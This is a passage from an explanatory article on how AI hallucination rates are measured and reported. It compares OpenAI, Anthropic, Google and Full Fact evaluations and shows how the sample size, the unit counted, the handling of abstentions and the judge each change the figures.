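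### A published rate that changed twice

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model, reports rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". The benchmark may not test facts about the world. The page lists it under alignment, and elsewhere states that Astra is three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. The ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 is 2.9, so the two statements may well describe the same test.

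The figures also changed after publication. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that later on launch day the page gave error rates of 2% for Astra and 9.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that both had returned to their original values by the following evening. Astra's advantage over its predecessor went from 66% fewer errors to 79%, then back to 66%.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. That variation could be as large as a 4.2% error rate itself. The margin of error also depends on the number of test items. With 200 items, it would be about 2.8 points on a rate of 4.2%, so a fall to 2% could easily be chance. With 5,000, it would be about 0.6 points, too small for chance to explain the same fall. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel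 and Mike Hardy pointed out that the system card doesn't give the number of test items.

### Anthropic, Google and Full Fact

The available figures for Anthropic and Google come from different kinds of test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports 70.2% correct answers on SimpleQA Verified and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience. The remaining 30% or so includes questions the model declined to answer, so it isn't an error rate. On ECLeKTic, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, the model answered 12.1% incorrectly. This was the lowest rate of the models compared, partly because Mythos Preview often said it was unsure.

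Google's researchers published the FACTS Leaderboard, a collection of factuality tests, in December 2025. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that even the best models were wrong about one time in three, with large differences between kinds of question. This doesn't show that other models are 40 times worse than GPT-5.2 Thinking, because its 0.8% is a share of claims in ordinary conversations, while the FACTS questions were meant to separate strong models.

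Both companies have since released newer models. AA-Omniscience tests those models on the same questions with the same scoring, so it is a better basis for comparing them, although it covers only short answers without search.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed civic topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Staff graded the answers by hand on five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

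Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. Several also presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A judge that checks one claim at a time could miss this mistake, because a government page for England would support the claim as written.

Asking the same questions every day also shows whether a chatbot is reliable or was merely right on the day of the test, but it doesn't add topics to the sample. Ten weeks of daily answers to 22 questions would come to 1,540 per chatbot, but a single question that the chatbot always got wrong would account for 4.5% of them. If a chatbot got two of the 22 questions wrong, the 95% interval for its error rate on similar questions would run from about 1% to 29%. The benchmark is therefore more useful for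 finding kinds of mistakes than for estimating how common they are.

The table summarises the main differences in method.

| Test | Questions | Grader | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 cards | Typical ChatGPT conversations | Model with web access | Wrong claims; answers with a major error |
| GPT-5.6 card | Fact-heavy, user-flagged and high-stakes prompts | Model with web access | Wrong claims; answers with any error |
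| GPT-6 Astra card | User-flagged conversations | Not stated | Answers with any error; answers that repeat the flagged error |
| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual questions | Model with a stored answer | Correct, incorrect and unattempted answers |
| Full Fact | 22 questions, asked daily | People | Five criteria, including factuality |

### How the same model can score under 1% and 40%

The GPT-5 card also includes public question sets. LongFact's model-written questions ask for detailed answers about broad concepts or specific things, such as people and places, while FActScore asks for biographies. For both, o3 listed the relevant claims in each answer, then checked them on the web in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. The models answered SimpleQA's short questions without web access.

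The table shows how much GPT-5 Thinking's error rate varies. The figures for LongFact and FActScore come from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

| Questions | Web access | Unit | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | On | Claims | 0.7% |
| LongFact, concepts | Off | Claims | 1.1% |
| FActScore biographies | On | Claims | 1.0% |
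| FActScore biographies | Off | Claims | 3.7% |
| ChatGPT conversations, August card | On | Claims | 4.5% |
| ChatGPT conversations, December card | On | Answers with a major error | 7.3% |
| SimpleQA | Off | Questions | 40% |

Web access made much more difference to biographies than to broad concepts, probably because biographies contain more dates and places that a model can look up but may not remember. It also helped weaker models more in absolute terms. o3's error rate on biographies fell from 24.2% to 5.7%.

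GPT-5 Thinking had a 40% error rate on SimpleQA without web access, but got only 3.7% of claims wrong in biographies that it also wrote without searching. The lack of web access therefore can't explain most of the 40%. The main difference is probably that the model can choose facts it knows when writing a biography, while a SimpleQA question requires one particular fact.

Suppose a model writes a biography with 30 claims. It is certain to get 29 right and has a 40% chance of getting the birth year wrong. On average, 0.4 of the 30 claims will be wrong, for a claim-level error rate of 1.3%. If the model is asked only for the birth year, its error rate is 40%, although its knowledge is the same. The share of biographies with at least one error would also be 40%.

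Another reason GPT-5.2 Thinking's error rates on HalluHard are in the tens of per cent is that HalluHard counts even a true claim as an error if the cited source doesn't fully support it.

### The denominator and the judge

For short questions, the error rate also depends on how it treats abstentions. Kalai and colleagues split two models' SimpleQA results into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The table adds GPT-5 Thinking and shows three different error rates calculated from the same replies.

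| Model | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 40% | 42% | 89% |
| GPT-5 Thinking mini | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 76% | 99% |

OpenAI calls the rate in the first column the hallucination rate, while Artificial Analysis uses that name for the third. GPT-5 Thinking mini looks better than the full model on both because it declined 52% of the questions, but it was wrong more often when it did answer. The second column is the most useful for someone deciding whether to trust an answer they have just received.

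For long answers, the rate depends in a similar way on whether claims that the judge marks "unsure" count as errors.

Changing the judge can change the measured error rate as much as changing the model being graded. SAFE would have reported more than twice as many unsupported sentences as DeepFact-Eval in the same research reports. Checking claims in batches of ten, as o3 did, may also miss errors, since DeepFact-Eval caught fewer when it checked claims that way.

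A very low reported error rate limits how many false alarms there can be. If a judge flags 0.8% of claims as errors, it can't have wrongly flagged more than 0.8% of them, but it may still have missed many errors.

### What a published rate should state

Two rates are safest to compare when the same tester produced them at the same time, with the same prompts and judge. For any other comparison, readers need these details:

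- **The model:** the exact version, its reasoning effort, its system instructions and whether it could search the web.
- **The prompts:** how many there were, how the tester chose them, and whether they came from an earlier model's failures.
- **The count:** whether the rate is a share of claims, answers or questions, what separates a major error from a minor one, and how it treats hedges, abstentions and "unsure" verdicts.
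- **The length:** the average number of claims per answer, for every model in the comparison.
- **The judge:** which model or people graded the answers, what evidence they had, and their sensitivity and specificity on known errors for each model tested.
- **The uncertainty:** a margin of error that covers mistakes by the judge as well as the choice of prompts.
- **Any revisions:** the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that he would like this to become an industry norm.
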